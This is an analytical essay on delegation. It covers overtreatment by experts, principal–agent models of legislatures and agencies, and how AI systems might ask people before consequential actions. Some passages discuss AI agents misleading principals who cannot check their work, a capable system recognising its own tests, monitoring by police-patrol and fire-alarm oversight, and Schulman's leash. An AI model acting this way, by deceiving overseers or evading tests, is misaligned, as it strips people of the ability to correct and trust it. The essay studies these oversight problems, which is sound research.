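Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge them. People can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they buy, and an experience good, such as wine, after they buy it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). They may never be able to judge a credence good, a category that Darby and Karni proposed in 1973. The usual examples are medical care, car repairs and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city.

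The seller of a credence good has a strong financial reason to cheat, and the customer can't tell afterwards that it happened. The seller can do more than the customer needs (overtreatment), do too little (undertreatment), or charge for something they did not provide (overcharging). Dulleck and Kerschbamer surveyed the theory in 2006.

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, measured overtreatment by sending one patient to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. The patient, a man in his twenties, had slight decay between two teeth. The decay was confined to the enamel and did not need a filling under Swiss dental guidelines. Four dentists who advised the researchers each agreed independently. The patient brought the same X-ray to every visit and asked for a diagnosis, a recommendation and a cost estimate.

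Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. These dentists each proposed between one and six fillings, involving 13 different teeth in total. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, or about $550. A patient who accepted every recommendation would have wasted about 149 francs per visit on average, nearly twice the price of a standard consultation. The fillings could also have made later decay more likely. When the researchers took another X-ray after the study, the original decay had not advanced.

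Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain much of this. The advising dentists said that the diagnosis took almost no effort and left hardly any room for error, although the patient had two even smaller patches of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling, which may have misled some dentists. But for each extra day that a patient had to wait for an appointment, the chance of a needless filling was more than one percentage point lower. Gottschalk and colleagues inferred that dentists with free time were creating work for themselves. They did not assign waiting times at random, however, so honest dentists may also attract more patients and so have longer waits.

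Still, 72% of the dentists gave the right advice to someone who had no way of checking it. The study could not show how often dentists do too little, because it would have been unethical to send them a patient who needed treatment and leave him untreated.

Losses can be larger elsewhere. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an experiment in India in which Das and colleagues sent health care providers test patients with the symptoms of one of three diseases. Of these providers, 70% gave some unnecessary treatment. In Greece, Balafoutas and colleagues found that taxi drivers took poorly informed passengers on detours more often than well-informed ones. Passengers who said their employer would pay also received worse treatment, and Kerschbamer and colleagues found a similar effect when computer repairs were covered by insurance.

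In all these experiments, the clients already knew what they wanted. The dental patient wanted healthy teeth and no needless bills, and the passengers wanted a short route to their destination. The losses come only from the difficulty of checking, so the experiments don't show how delegation goes when the client has no wish to begin with.

### What stands in for checking

The simplest substitute for checking an expert's work is a result that the client can see. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, johnswentworth (2023) doubted that visible results explain much of the success of delegation. He was criticizing the plan of having AI systems work out how to make AI safe. The post begins with a comedy sketch in which clients ask an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, in green and transparent ink. He thought roughly this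 happens by default when people hire others to do thinking that they could not do themselves.

In the comments, he said that outsourcing mostly succeeds where clients could have done the work themselves, where only appearances matter, or where the product is standardised. He thought standardisation matters because experts can then tell, to some extent, when other experts get it wrong. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work.

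Another commenter, Jonathan Paulson, replied that companies make iPhones and modern aeroplanes even though no individual could design one. johnswentworth answered that a leader only needs to be able to do any single piece of the work, down to the standard parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done this at Apple and that his successor, Tim Cook, could not. That guess is hard to test, and it leaves out a simpler explanation from a commenter called DirectedEvolution, that some results are easy to check even when they are hard to achieve. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon without understanding rockets, because it was easy to see whether they had landed. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because doctors in his time had no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked. johnswentworth largely accepted this explanation.

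People can safely delegate a great deal to an AI system they do not understand, provided they can recognise success. The board can judge the cheaper heart drug by its costs and survival rates. But if a dementia drug also dulls grief, the board can watch dementia rates fall and still not know whether the programme has succeeded.

A client who can't judge the result can ask for a second opinion. On half of his visits, the dental patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice, and was waiting for an answer. This made no significant difference to the rate of needless fillings. In a Chinese experiment by Currie and colleagues, which Gottschalk and colleagues also describe, test patients with flu-like complaints visited hospital doctors who earned kickbacks on the drugs they prescribed. The doctors gave antibiotics to 64% of the patients who gave no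 sign of knowing about the misuse of antibiotics, but to only 39% of those who showed that they knew. General knowledge about flu applies to every patient, whereas a decayed tooth has to be examined individually, so the patients who gained were those who could partly check the advice themselves.

Second opinions from AI would be cheap enough for a client to get one before every decision. Their value depends on whether the second system makes the same mistakes as the first.

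Licensing keeps out people with no training, but more than a quarter of the 180 dentists recommended needless work despite practising in a regulated profession with binding treatment guidelines. Swiss rules also require dentists to display their price level in the practice, and 60% of these dentists did not. Those who complied recommended fewer needless fillings, perhaps because people who follow one rule tend to follow others. In India, unqualified private providers did as well as public ones because they put in more effort. An official could license every copy of an AI model at once, which is simpler than examining people one at a time. But the licence would be little evidence of how well the next version works, or how well the model handles tasks the examiners had not thought of.

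Liability works best against undertreatment, because a patient who stays ill eventually realises that something is wrong. A patient with a needless filling has a working tooth and sees no reason to sue. An AI system has no savings or career to lose, so a court would have to penalise its developer, and could do so only for harm that somebody notices.

Reputation has the same weakness, since it can reflect only what customers discover, but it seems to restrain experts somewhat. In a study of car repairs, Rasch and Waibel found that garages had more incentive to overcharge when they cared little about their reputation or were in financial trouble. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) reports significantly more fraud in the laboratory when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. An AI developer has more to lose than a single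 garage, because one exposed fault damages the reputation of every copy. But it may also be competing on price, and some of its customers' losses will never be discovered.

This leaves experts policing other experts, the safeguard that Hardwig and johnswentworth both relied on. The dental experiment depended on it too, since the only basis for calling fifty recommendations wrong was the judgment of four other dentists. Professions do this imperfectly. Goldman warned that a whole field can share a bias, for example by exaggerating its findings to attract funding, and that laypeople will struggle to detect it. Still, dentists have some independence from one another, because they train in different places and work for themselves, and they can examine the same tooth.

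There is no comparable profession of independent AI advisers. Copies of one model are close to Goldman's guru and followers, whose agreement adds no further evidence. Human experts can check AI systems as long as they can do the same work, or at least recognise when it is done badly, and the optimists' case depends on this remaining true as the systems improve. People might also use one AI system to check another, though this has its own difficulties.

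### Cheap testing

AI systems are much easier to test than dentists. Gottschalk and colleagues sent more than 6,000 emails to find their test patient, interviewed the candidates, and trained the one they chose, giving him a script and clothes to wear. Each dentist saw him only once, so the study could not show whether a lapse was occasional or habitual. A hospital network could test an AI system on thousands of invented patients, changing one detail at a time, such as the patient's income or the profit on a drug, and repeat the whole test after every update.

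Testing could give the board evidence about the system that patients have never had about their dentists. If the system recommended no needless treatment in 3,000 independent test cases, the board could be fairly confident that its true rate of needless treatment was below 0.1%, because a system with a 0.1% rate would pass such a test only about 5% of the time.

The network could also remove some of the motives for bad advice. In theory, dentists would have no financial reason to prefer one treatment to another if every treatment earned the same profit, but Gottschalk and colleagues thought this was impossible in practice. It would be easier with an AI system, whose supplier could charge a flat fee whatever the system recommended. If the supplier charged by use instead, having idle computers might give it a reason to encourage unnecessary work, just as an empty afternoon might for a dentist.

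But the 3,000 test cases are useful only if somebody knows which treatments are needless, and the result applies only to similar cases. Jeremy Gillen's worry about corrigible AI also applies, since a sufficiently capable system might recognise the tests. Testing therefore works best for routine medical decisions and offers almost nothing on the grief-dulling drug, because nobody could say which answers are correct.

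### When should people defer to an AI?

Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asked when a person should trust an AI system's output over human judgement. He thought some systems could count as "artificial epistemic authorities", meaning roughly that they are reliable and better placed than the user to answer questions in some field. The simplest policy towards such a system is to replace your own reasons with its verdict. The argument for this is that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own opinion will usually make its answers worse.

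The arithmetic supports this argument. Suppose an AI system gets 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a doctor gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases, and the doctor is right in only about one in six of those. A doctor who overruled the system in a random half of the disagreements would be right 87.5% of the time, compared with 95% for a doctor who always deferred.

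Lange nevertheless argued against users fully replacing their own reasons with the system's verdict. A successful system can lead users to assume, perhaps wrongly, that it has considered everything they know. It also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that a human expert gives when unsure. And if it doesn't explain its verdict, users who have abandoned their own reasons are left with none.

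He proposed that an AI's output should add to a person's reasons, and that users should defer to it by default. They should withhold or reconsider that deference if the question is outside the field in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if they have relevant information that the system probably did not consider.

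These conditions help only if they pick out the right disagreements. In the example, overruling the system helps only in a group of disagreements where the doctor is right more than half the time. Questions outside the validated field may plausibly be such a group. If the system's accuracy fell to 60% there and the doctor's stayed at 80%, the doctor would be right in about 73% of their disagreements. The condition about other AIs is weaker, because a second copy of the model will often fail to object. Lange also thought that constant deference could make experts lose the skills they need to notice when something is wrong. He hoped his approach would reduce this risk by keeping them involved.

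Lange concluded that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. Some medical imaging systems come close because they have a narrow task, undergo clinical trials and let doctors question odd results. Under his rule, the hospital board should not defer to its system about muted grief, because nobody has validated any system on that question. His rule doesn't cover what the board should do instead.

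### Do more capable agents cost their principals more?

Agency loss is the difference between what the principal would have wanted and what the agent delivers. The dental experiment gives some reason to doubt that this loss will grow as AI systems improve and the gap between them and their principals widens. The patient already had no way to check the dentists, and his diagnosis was easy, so a more skilled dentist would not have had much more room to cheat. Overtreatment varied with how much free time the dentists had, which suggests that incentives matter more than the size of the gap.

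A principal can also be better off with an agent who causes a larger loss. Suppose a drug buyer saves the hospital network 100,000 francs a year but wastes 10,000 on favours to a friendly supplier. A more capable buyer saves 300,000 and wastes 60,000. The loss is six times as large, but the network keeps 240,000 francs instead of 90,000.

However, the dentists' patient had protections that may not hold if the agent becomes much more capable. He could refuse the fillings and go to another dentist, and other dentists could recognise bad advice. Most of the dentists were also honest when they had little to fear from dishonesty. Gottschalk and colleagues suggested that altruism and ethical norms probably influence experts more in health care than in similar markets. An AI system has to get an equivalent of those norms from training, and the comparison with human experts was supposed to help answer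 whether training can reliably provide one.

The network's loss also stays small only while the agent's power is limited. The drug buyer can't waste more than the drug budget, and a dentist can do little to change whether a patient wants healthy teeth. But an AI system that advises the board on the grief-dulling drug may influence what the board comes to want. The loss then becomes hard to define, because there is no earlier wish to compare the result with.

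## What do legislatures lose when they delegate to agencies?

Much like the hospital board, a legislature that sets up an agency to regulate airlines or broadcasting hands decisions to people who know more than its members do and whose work they mostly cannot check. Legislatures are easier to study, though, because political scientists can read their laws and measure how much freedom each one grants. Some of those laws are also old enough that we can see what happened after legislators delegated a question on which they had no settled view.

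### Why legislatures delegate

Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compared delegation to a company's choice between making a part and buying it. Members of the US Congress can write detailed rules in committee, but this takes time and expertise, and members tend to trade favours for their districts. Or they can pass a general law and let an agency fill in the details, at the risk that it will do something they dislike. Epstein and O'Halloran expected legislators to delegate up to the point where the drawbacks of the two options balance, judging both by their effect on re-election.

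Airline safety is a good subject to delegate. It is technical, nearly everyone wants fewer accidents, legislators get little credit when planes land safely, and the agency's failures are easy to see. Taxation is technical too, but Congress writes tax law in great detail because members can win support by granting tax breaks to particular industries.

Agency loss can arise because the principal cannot see what the agent does (hidden action) or what the agent is trying to achieve (hidden motive). An inspector who files reports on factories he never visited is an example of hidden action. An official who writes a lenient rule for an industry he hopes to join has a hidden motive, even though the rule itself is public. Epstein and O'Halloran quote the political scientist Terry Moe, who wrote that Congress cannot know "exactly what its expert agents are doing or why".

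Legislators can also lose control of policy even when they can see what the agency is doing. Suppose the House of Representatives wants 30 units of some regulation, the Senate wants 50 and the President wants 70, and they agree on a law meant to produce 50. The agency wants 90. If it sets the level at 70, Congress needs a new law to bring it back down, and the President will veto one because 70 is what he wants. Unless two-thirds of each house votes to override him, the policy stays at 70. Epstein and O'Halloran call this bureaucratic drift, and point out that Congress can limit it by writing a range into the original law. If the law had allowed only levels from 45 to 55, the agency could not have gone above 55.

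### How legislators keep control

Legislators can look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls this police-patrol oversight and contrasts it with fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators make it easy for citizens and interest groups to watch the agency, then wait for them to complain. Police patrols take a lot of time and effort. Fire alarms take much less, because companies, unions and campaign groups usually know their own field well and are eager to say when a decision has hurt them.

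Control is hard to measure because, if fire alarms work perfectly, agencies never step out of line and nobody has to complain. Until the late 1970s, most scholars thought Congress had little influence over agencies because it rarely cut their budgets, revised their mandates or rejected nominees to run them. But as Epstein and O'Halloran explain, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that an agency that feared punishment would behave well and never be punished. Rare punishment is therefore consistent with both complete control and none. Similarly, a hospital board that has heard no complaints about its AI system can't tell from that alone whether the system is under control.

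Later research suggests that legislators are less passive than they once seemed. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) found that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein argued in *Congress in the Administrative State* that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although Congress is poorly designed to provide it. But a complaint also has to lead somebody to act, and Hall and Miler (2008) noted that political scientists knew far less about when individual legislators intervene than about the institutions that let them.

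Fire alarms also favour people who know they have been affected and have an organisation to complain through. Airlines will complain to Congress about a costly safety rule much faster than passengers will complain about a weak one.

Legislators can instead control how an agency decides. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) treated political control as a principal–agent problem and studied two kinds of remedy, administrative procedures and oversight (monitoring, rewards and punishments). Even when Congress cannot foresee a decision, it can specify in advance whom the agency must consult, what evidence it must consider and who may appeal.

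This makes procedures the most promising tool when intent runs out. The hospital board could require its AI system to hear from pharmacists, patients and bereaved families before it recommends any drug that alters emotion, even if the board doesn't know what it wants the answer to be. But the board has to write that list before anyone knows whom the new drug will affect, so the list couldn't include people who have lived with muted grief for thirty years.

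Spending and time limits are blunter controls. Epstein and O'Halloran found that, of 257 important US laws passed between 1947 and 1992, about half contained spending limits and about half contained time limits on the powers they granted. A spending limit reduces how much an agency can waste but does little to change its aims. A time limit changes who has to act. In the drift example, the President could protect the agency's choice by refusing to sign any new bill. If the agency's powers expired after five years, he would need both houses to agree to renew them.

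The last resort is to rewrite the law, which needs the same agreement among the House, Senate and President that made drift possible.

### When do legislators grant discretion?

Epstein and O'Halloran built an index of how much discretion each of the 257 laws gave the executive branch. They started with r, the share of a law's main provisions that delegated authority, and reduced it in proportion to k, the number of kinds of constraint the law contained. They counted fourteen possible kinds, such as time limits, public hearings and appeals, so the index is r × (1 − k/14). A law that delegates in 20 of its 40 provisions and has seven kinds of constraint would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

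The average score was 0.18. Twenty-five laws, many of them on taxes, social security or the minimum wage, delegated nothing, and only nine scored above 0.5. Discretion was highest in the 1960s and lower in the 1980s. Over the whole period, Congress delegated at a fairly constant rate but added more constraints. This is evidence against the view that legislators simply give their power away.

Congress granted less discretion when the President's opponents controlled at least one house, by about 0.04, or more than a fifth of the average discretion score. It granted more when a subject was complex, as measured mainly by how many hearings the relevant committees held. Legislators therefore seem to delegate more when they trust the agent and when they need its knowledge. However, Lavertu (2013) reanalysed the data and found that public attention to an issue, measured by Gallup polls, predicted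 delegation far more reliably than measures of conflict such as divided government.

A legislature may also want to constrain an agency but be unable to. In *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001) pointed out that many American state legislators work part-time for low pay and may not know enough to write detailed instructions. They studied state laws from 1995 and 1996 on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and found that legislatures wrote more detailed laws when both chambers opposed the governor, when the legislatures were more professional, and when they had no easier way to control the agency. Huber and Shipan extended this work to 19 parliamentary democracies in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002). They found, for example, that Ireland passed a precise law against sexual harassment while Germany passed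 a much vaguer one, and argued that such differences are systematic and even predictable.

This research measures how much discretion legislators grant, but not how much they lose by granting it. The index counts a provision that requires an agency to serve the public interest the same as one that lets it choose when benefit cheques go out. Measuring the loss requires knowing what the legislators wanted, and economists who model delegation simply assume that they wanted something definite.

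### The cost of a biased expert

The standard model comes from *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), by the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose the right policy is a number t between 0 and 1, and every number is equally likely. The legislature does not know t, but an expert does. The legislature's loss is the squared distance between the policy and t, so a policy that is wrong by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04. The expert's loss is the squared distance between the policy and t + b, where b is a fixed bias, here 0.1.

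If the legislature decides alone, its best choice is 0.5. Its expected loss is the average of (0.5 − t)² over all values of t, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The legislature could instead ask the expert and then decide. If it simply believed him, he would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If it corrected for this, he would exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such an adviser will in effect reveal only which of several ranges t falls in. With a bias of 0.1, he can credibly distinguish at most two. Call them "low" and "high", with a boundary at a. The legislature responds with the midpoint of whichever range he names, a/2 or (1 + a)/2. For his reports to be honest, an expert who sees t = a must find the two responses equally good, so his preferred policy, a + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

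a + 0.1 = (a/2 + (1 + a)/2)/2 = a/2 + 0.25.

This gives a = 0.3. The legislature therefore sets policy at 0.15 when it hears "low" and at 0.65 when it hears "high". A range of width w contributes w³/12 to the expected loss, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Three ranges would not fit, because each must be 0.4 wider than the one below it, and the widths would add up to more than 1.2.

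If the legislature delegates fully, the expert always sets the policy 0.1 too high, so the loss is always 0.1², or 0.010. This small, constant error is better for the legislature than deciding for itself with vague advice. In general, the loss under full delegation is b², which is less than 1/12 when b is below about 0.289, and in that range full delegation also beats hearing advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than just consult one, unless their conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

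The legislature can do better still by capping the expert's choice at some number c. If t is below c − b, the expert picks t + b and the loss is b². If t is higher, he picks c. The expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3.

The derivative of L is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 0.9, and the loss falls to b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0087. The cap takes effect only when t is between 0.8 and 1, and 0.9 is the legislature's best guess in those cases.

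| Arrangement | Expected loss, bias 0.1 | Expected loss, bias 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Legislature hears advice, then decides | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Delegation with the best cap | 0.0087 (cap 0.9) | 0.075 (cap 0.6) |

The cap hardly matters when the expert nearly agrees with the legislature, but it makes a big difference when he doesn't. With a bias of 0.4, his advice is worthless, and the legislature loses almost twice as much by delegating fully as by deciding alone. Delegating with a cap is still slightly better than deciding alone, and it remains better than both alternatives for any bias below 0.5.

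Dessein found that keeping a right of veto, though it seems safer than a cap, typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an expert who fears a veto proposes what the legislature will accept, so his proposals reveal less of what he knows. In *Accept or Reject*, Sørensen found that when a principal can only approve or refuse a project, listening to a biased agent's recommendation leads to the same outcome as letting the agent decide. The more biased the agent, the more often the principal approves a bad project. Many decisions that AI systems bring to people are also choices to approve or refuse.

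*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) showed that, in this model, a principal can do better with a less expert agent when the bias is moderate. Suppose the bias is 0.4 and the agent knows only whether t is in the lower or upper half of the range. The legislature lets him choose between 0.41 and 0.9. If t is in the lower half, he expects it to be 0.25 and would like a policy of 0.65, which is slightly closer to 0.41 than to 0.9, so he chooses 0.41. If t is in the upper half, he chooses 0.9. Like a fully informed expert, he would like to exaggerate t, but when t is in the lower half he can do so only by choosing 0.9, which is too high even for him. The legislature's expected loss is about 0.045, compared with 0.075 for a fully informed expert under the best cap.

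So an agent's greater expertise helps the principal when their aims are close, but it can hurt when their aims are moderately far apart. The drug buyer's greater skill left the hospital network better off even though he also wasted more, but that won't always happen.

In all these versions, the legislature lacks only facts. If it learned the value of t, it would immediately know what it wanted. The loss, (policy − t)², is defined only if t exists.

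### A mandate without a wish

American legislators had no such number when they wrote the Radio Act of 1927. In 1926, radio stations were choosing their own frequencies and drowning each other out. The Act created the Federal Radio Commission and told it to license stations as the public interest, convenience and necessity required. Members of Congress clearly wanted the interference to stop. They also barred the commission from censoring programmes, and required a station that gave airtime to one election candidate to offer the same to the others. But regular broadcasting was less than a decade old, and Congress had no settled view about what radio was for or who should pay for it.

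When members of Congress knew what they wanted, they corrected the Federal Radio Commission quickly. Many from the South and West thought the North-East had too many radio stations, and in 1928 Congress ordered the commission to divide licences and transmitting power equally among the country's five zones.

Congress had given the commission no instruction on whether commercial or non-profit stations should dominate. The commission reorganised the airwaves in 1928 and gave most of the best frequencies to large commercial stations. It reasoned that a station with programmes for a general audience served the public better than one that promoted a particular cause. Many university and other non-profit stations lost hours or closed. In 1934, Congress replaced the commission with today's Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept the phrase about the public interest. The Senate voted down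 a proposal to reserve a quarter of radio channels for non-profit organisations. By then commercial radio had millions of listeners and an industry to lobby for it. In 1967, Congress created a system of federal funding for public broadcasting but left the commercial system in place.

Legislators sometimes learned what they wanted from the agency. In 1949 the FCC announced that broadcasters had to cover controversial public issues and give time to opposing views, a policy known as the fairness doctrine. Congress had never asked for it but came to value it. By 1987 the FCC wanted to abandon the policy, and Congress passed a bill to write it into law. President Reagan vetoed the bill, Congress did not override him, and the FCC dropped the doctrine that August. This was bureaucratic drift, but the agency departed from a wish that its own earlier decision had helped create.

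The fire alarm did work for children's television, though Congress took six years to respond. In 1984 the FCC removed its limits on television advertising, including advertising to children. Parents' groups had campaigned on the issue since the late 1960s, and in 1990 Congress passed a law that limited advertising during children's programmes and required the FCC to consider, when renewing a station's licence, whether the station had served children's educational needs.

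This history gives some support to optimists about delegation. Congress did not need a complete theory of broadcasting in 1927, and its members formed wishes about fairness and children by seeing what the FCC did. But the case of the non-profit stations is harder to interpret. When the Senate accepted commercial radio in 1934, its members may have discovered that they liked it or simply grown used to it.

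A small change to the model shows why a legislature's acceptance of a policy is weak evidence that delegation served it well. Let d be the policy the agency chose and x the policy the legislature would have come to want if it had lived with the alternatives too. Suppose the legislature's actual wish ends up a fraction m of the way from x to d, because people get used to what they have. The legislature then perceives a loss of (1 − m)² times the true one. If d is 0.1 away from x, the true loss is 0.010. If m is 0.8, the legislature perceives a loss of only 0.0004 and will reasonably think delegation has gone very well. The calculation also assumes that x exists, which is itself in doubt.

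One rough way to look for habit in a legislature's later acceptance of a delegation is to compare legislatures that started differently. Britain gave broadcasting to the BBC, a public corporation funded by a fee from listeners, and Parliament let it keep its monopoly for decades, while Congress kept mostly commercial stations. Each legislature broadly stayed with the system it had, which suggests that early choices shaped later wishes. But the two systems also became more alike when Parliament authorised commercial television in 1954 and Congress moved towards public broadcasting in 1967. Comparing two countries with different politics cannot settle how much of each legislature's view was habit, but the partial convergence is a reason not to dismiss all later acceptance as habit.

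### What carries over to AI

The model's main lesson is that a principal who lacks information can gain by delegating to an agent whose aims differ only slightly from the principal's. This applies to AI as well as to officials, but the gain depends on knowing roughly how large the difference is. If the legislature sets a cap of 0.9 because it believes the bias is 0.1, and the bias is really 0.4, its expected loss is about 0.102, which is worse than deciding alone. Legislators can guess at an official's aims from the party of the President who appointed him. An AI system has no party, and its developer's commercial interests reveal only some of its biases. Repeated testing on questions that people already know the answers to can reveal others.

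The legislature in the model also has to rely on an expert who misleads it whenever that serves his aims. Much of the work on corrigible AI tries to build agents that don't do this. If an agent honestly reported t, the legislature could choose exactly the right policy itself and would need to delegate only to save time, which matters when overseers have many decisions to make and few hours. Paul Christiano's corrigible agent and the one Potham and Harms proposed both aim to keep the principal informed in this way. If either design worked, the case for letting AI systems decide would rest mostly on speed and cost, and the model would give much less reason to accept a biased decision-maker.

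Some of the tools legislators use to control officials should work better on AI systems. A hospital network can record every order its system places, and a second AI system could read all the records, so police patrols would take much less work. The records would reveal hidden action but not necessarily hidden motive, since an order for an expensive drug looks the same whether or not the system placed it for the patients' benefit. Procedures also become easier to enforce. The network's software can refuse to release a drug until the people the board named have replied, whereas an official may consult them only as a formality. Unlike Congress, which usually needs the president's signature to change a law, the board can change its instructions alone, provided that it has kept the staff and suppliers it would need to run the programme differently.

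A time limit may be the most useful of these instruments for the grief-dulling drug. If the system's authority to offer it lapsed after two years, the programme could not continue just because nobody objected. But the board would be judging the drug after living with it for two years, and the calculation about acceptance applies to the board as much as to Congress. The board could reduce this problem by asking people who had not lived with the drug, such as the board of a hospital network that had refused it.

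None of this can help unless somebody notices that the question is open. The board would probably instruct its system to serve patients' health, which is about as vague as "the public interest," the phrase Congress gave the radio commissioners. The commissioners treated that phrase as if it already settled whether to prefer commercial or non-profit stations, and they did not go back to Congress to ask. An AI system that is good at interpreting instructions could easily treat the board's instruction the same way.

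## Can an AI know which decisions to bring to a person?

The optimists' third premise is that an AI system can ask before it makes a choice its principal has not settled. To do so, the system must notice that there is a question, which the radio commissioners apparently failed to do. It must then judge that the question is worth somebody's time, and stop to ask it.

### Schulman's leash

In the short talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed a procedure for AI systems to ask people for decisions. He expected a problem to remain even if developers got AI systems to do what they intend. AI would come to outperform people at nearly every job, giving companies, and perhaps armies and governments, strong economic reasons to let it run them. He suggested building capable systems that limit their own autonomy. He called this limit a leash, though he said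 the word was slightly wrong because the model itself would enforce it.

People would first define which actions are consequential. Schulman's examples were a transaction above some value and a decision that significantly affects a person, such as firing them. Before taking any such action, the AI would have to get a person's approval, and that person would have to understand the AI's reasons and the action's benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay". The AI may have to teach them the background first, and may even quiz them on it.

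Suppose the hospital board's list of consequential actions includes replacing a drug that doctors prescribe. The system proposes replacing an old blood thinner with a new one that prevents more strokes but has no antidote. It would explain this tradeoff to a board member, describe how doctors treat uncontrolled bleeding, and ask what would happen to a patient on the new drug who needed emergency surgery. The member's approval would not count until they answered correctly.

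Schulman thought developers could start on this immediately. An assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another site would protect its user against some frauds. But he also called the idea deeply flawed. Approvals slow everything down, so there would be a lot of pressure to drop them. He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators would be pushed to stop AI from doing things it should be able to do. His example was the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every occupation did the same, people would lose many of the benefits of AI.

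The list is another weak point, since somebody has to write it in advance. An order for look-alike heart tablets costs little and affects nobody in particular on the day the system places it, so neither of Schulman's examples would catch it. A quiz also has limits when intent runs out, because a board member could answer every question about the grief-dulling drug correctly and still have no view on whether doctors should offer it.

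### When is it worth asking?

Instead of relying only on a list, an AI could weigh each decision. Let p be the chance that the person would object to the action, H the harm done if the AI goes ahead against their wishes, and c the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay. The AI should ask when

p × H > c.

Suppose asking costs $20, and taking an action the person would object to causes $5,000 of harm. If there is a 2% chance that the person would object, the expected harm is $100, so the AI should ask. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $5, so it should proceed without asking. The expected harm equals the cost of asking when the chance is 0.4%.

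This version assumes that asking always prevents the harm. If the person catches only a share q of the actions they would object to on reflection, the gain from asking is q × p × H − c. Schulman's teaching and quizzes raise both q and c. In the 2% case, a quick click that costs $2 and catches a tenth of the bad actions gains $8. A proper explanation costs $60 but gains more, $30, because it catches nine-tenths of them.

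The rule also changes when a choice repeats. Suppose the system expects to face the same choice 500 times this year, and the person would object either every time or never. One answer settles all 500 cases, so even at a 0.1% chance of objection, asking once prevents an expected $2,500 of harm and costs $20. So a good agent should often ask about a policy, even if no single use of it would justify a question.

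When intent runs out, as with the grief-dulling drug, there may be no fact about whether the board would object to the action itself. The system can still use p for the chance that the board would object to not being asked, but only if it recognises that the drug raises a question the board would want to decide. Paul Christiano's corrigible agent relies on the same kind of wish to be asked.

### Unfamiliar situations

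An AI estimates p best where it has a long record. After 10,000 orders for ordinary antibiotics, the hospital system can predict which kinds of order pharmacists will complain about. It has no such record for the first drug that alters emotion, so it has to extrapolate, as the pharmacy's tablet classifier did with the vitamin capsule.

A system that allowed for its own ignorance would ask more often. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance to a situation being of a familiar kind, in which people object 0.1% of the time, and a 10% chance to its being of a new kind, in which they object 30% of the time. The overall chance of an objection is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. With the same $5,000 at stake, the expected harm is about $155, which is more than the $20 cost of asking, so the system asks. If it puts the chance of a new kind at only 1%, the expected harm falls to $19.95, and it proceeds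 without asking. Its decision depends almost entirely on how well it can recognize a new kind of situation.

In his research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that many failures of AI systems come from distribution shift, and that no amount of training removes it. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a clean counter and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything, and people are too slow and too few to watch every action. He therefore wants agents to detect when a situation is unfamiliar, ask for help, and do nothing, or something known to be safe, until help arrives.

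Even in a simple game, it is difficult for an AI to detect when it should ask for help. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end during training. The trained agent collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his colleagues then let the agent hand control to an expert when it seemed unsure, and compared ways of deciding when to do so. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. The two best methods were simple. One asked when the agent's preferred move had a low probability, and the other asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step.

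Even the best methods were only moderately successful. The fixed-probability method probably worked because an agent that has spent a long time in a level is likely to be in trouble, and because running to the wrong wall in the meantime did no harm. An agent that did damage along the way would need to ask earlier.

Results for language models are more encouraging. Plaut and his colleagues tested 15 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions and compared each model's confidence with how often it was right. In models trained to chat, confidence did not match accuracy, and more capable models were no better. But the models were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and in more capable models, confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right.

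The ask-or-act rule needs an actual probability, so knowing which cases are riskier is not enough. Plaut gives the example of a model that is 90% confident whenever it is right and 80% confident whenever it is wrong. Developers who tested it on questions with known answers could learn to treat 80% as a sign that the model is wrong. They could not do this for a new kind of question, because they would have no answers to test it on.

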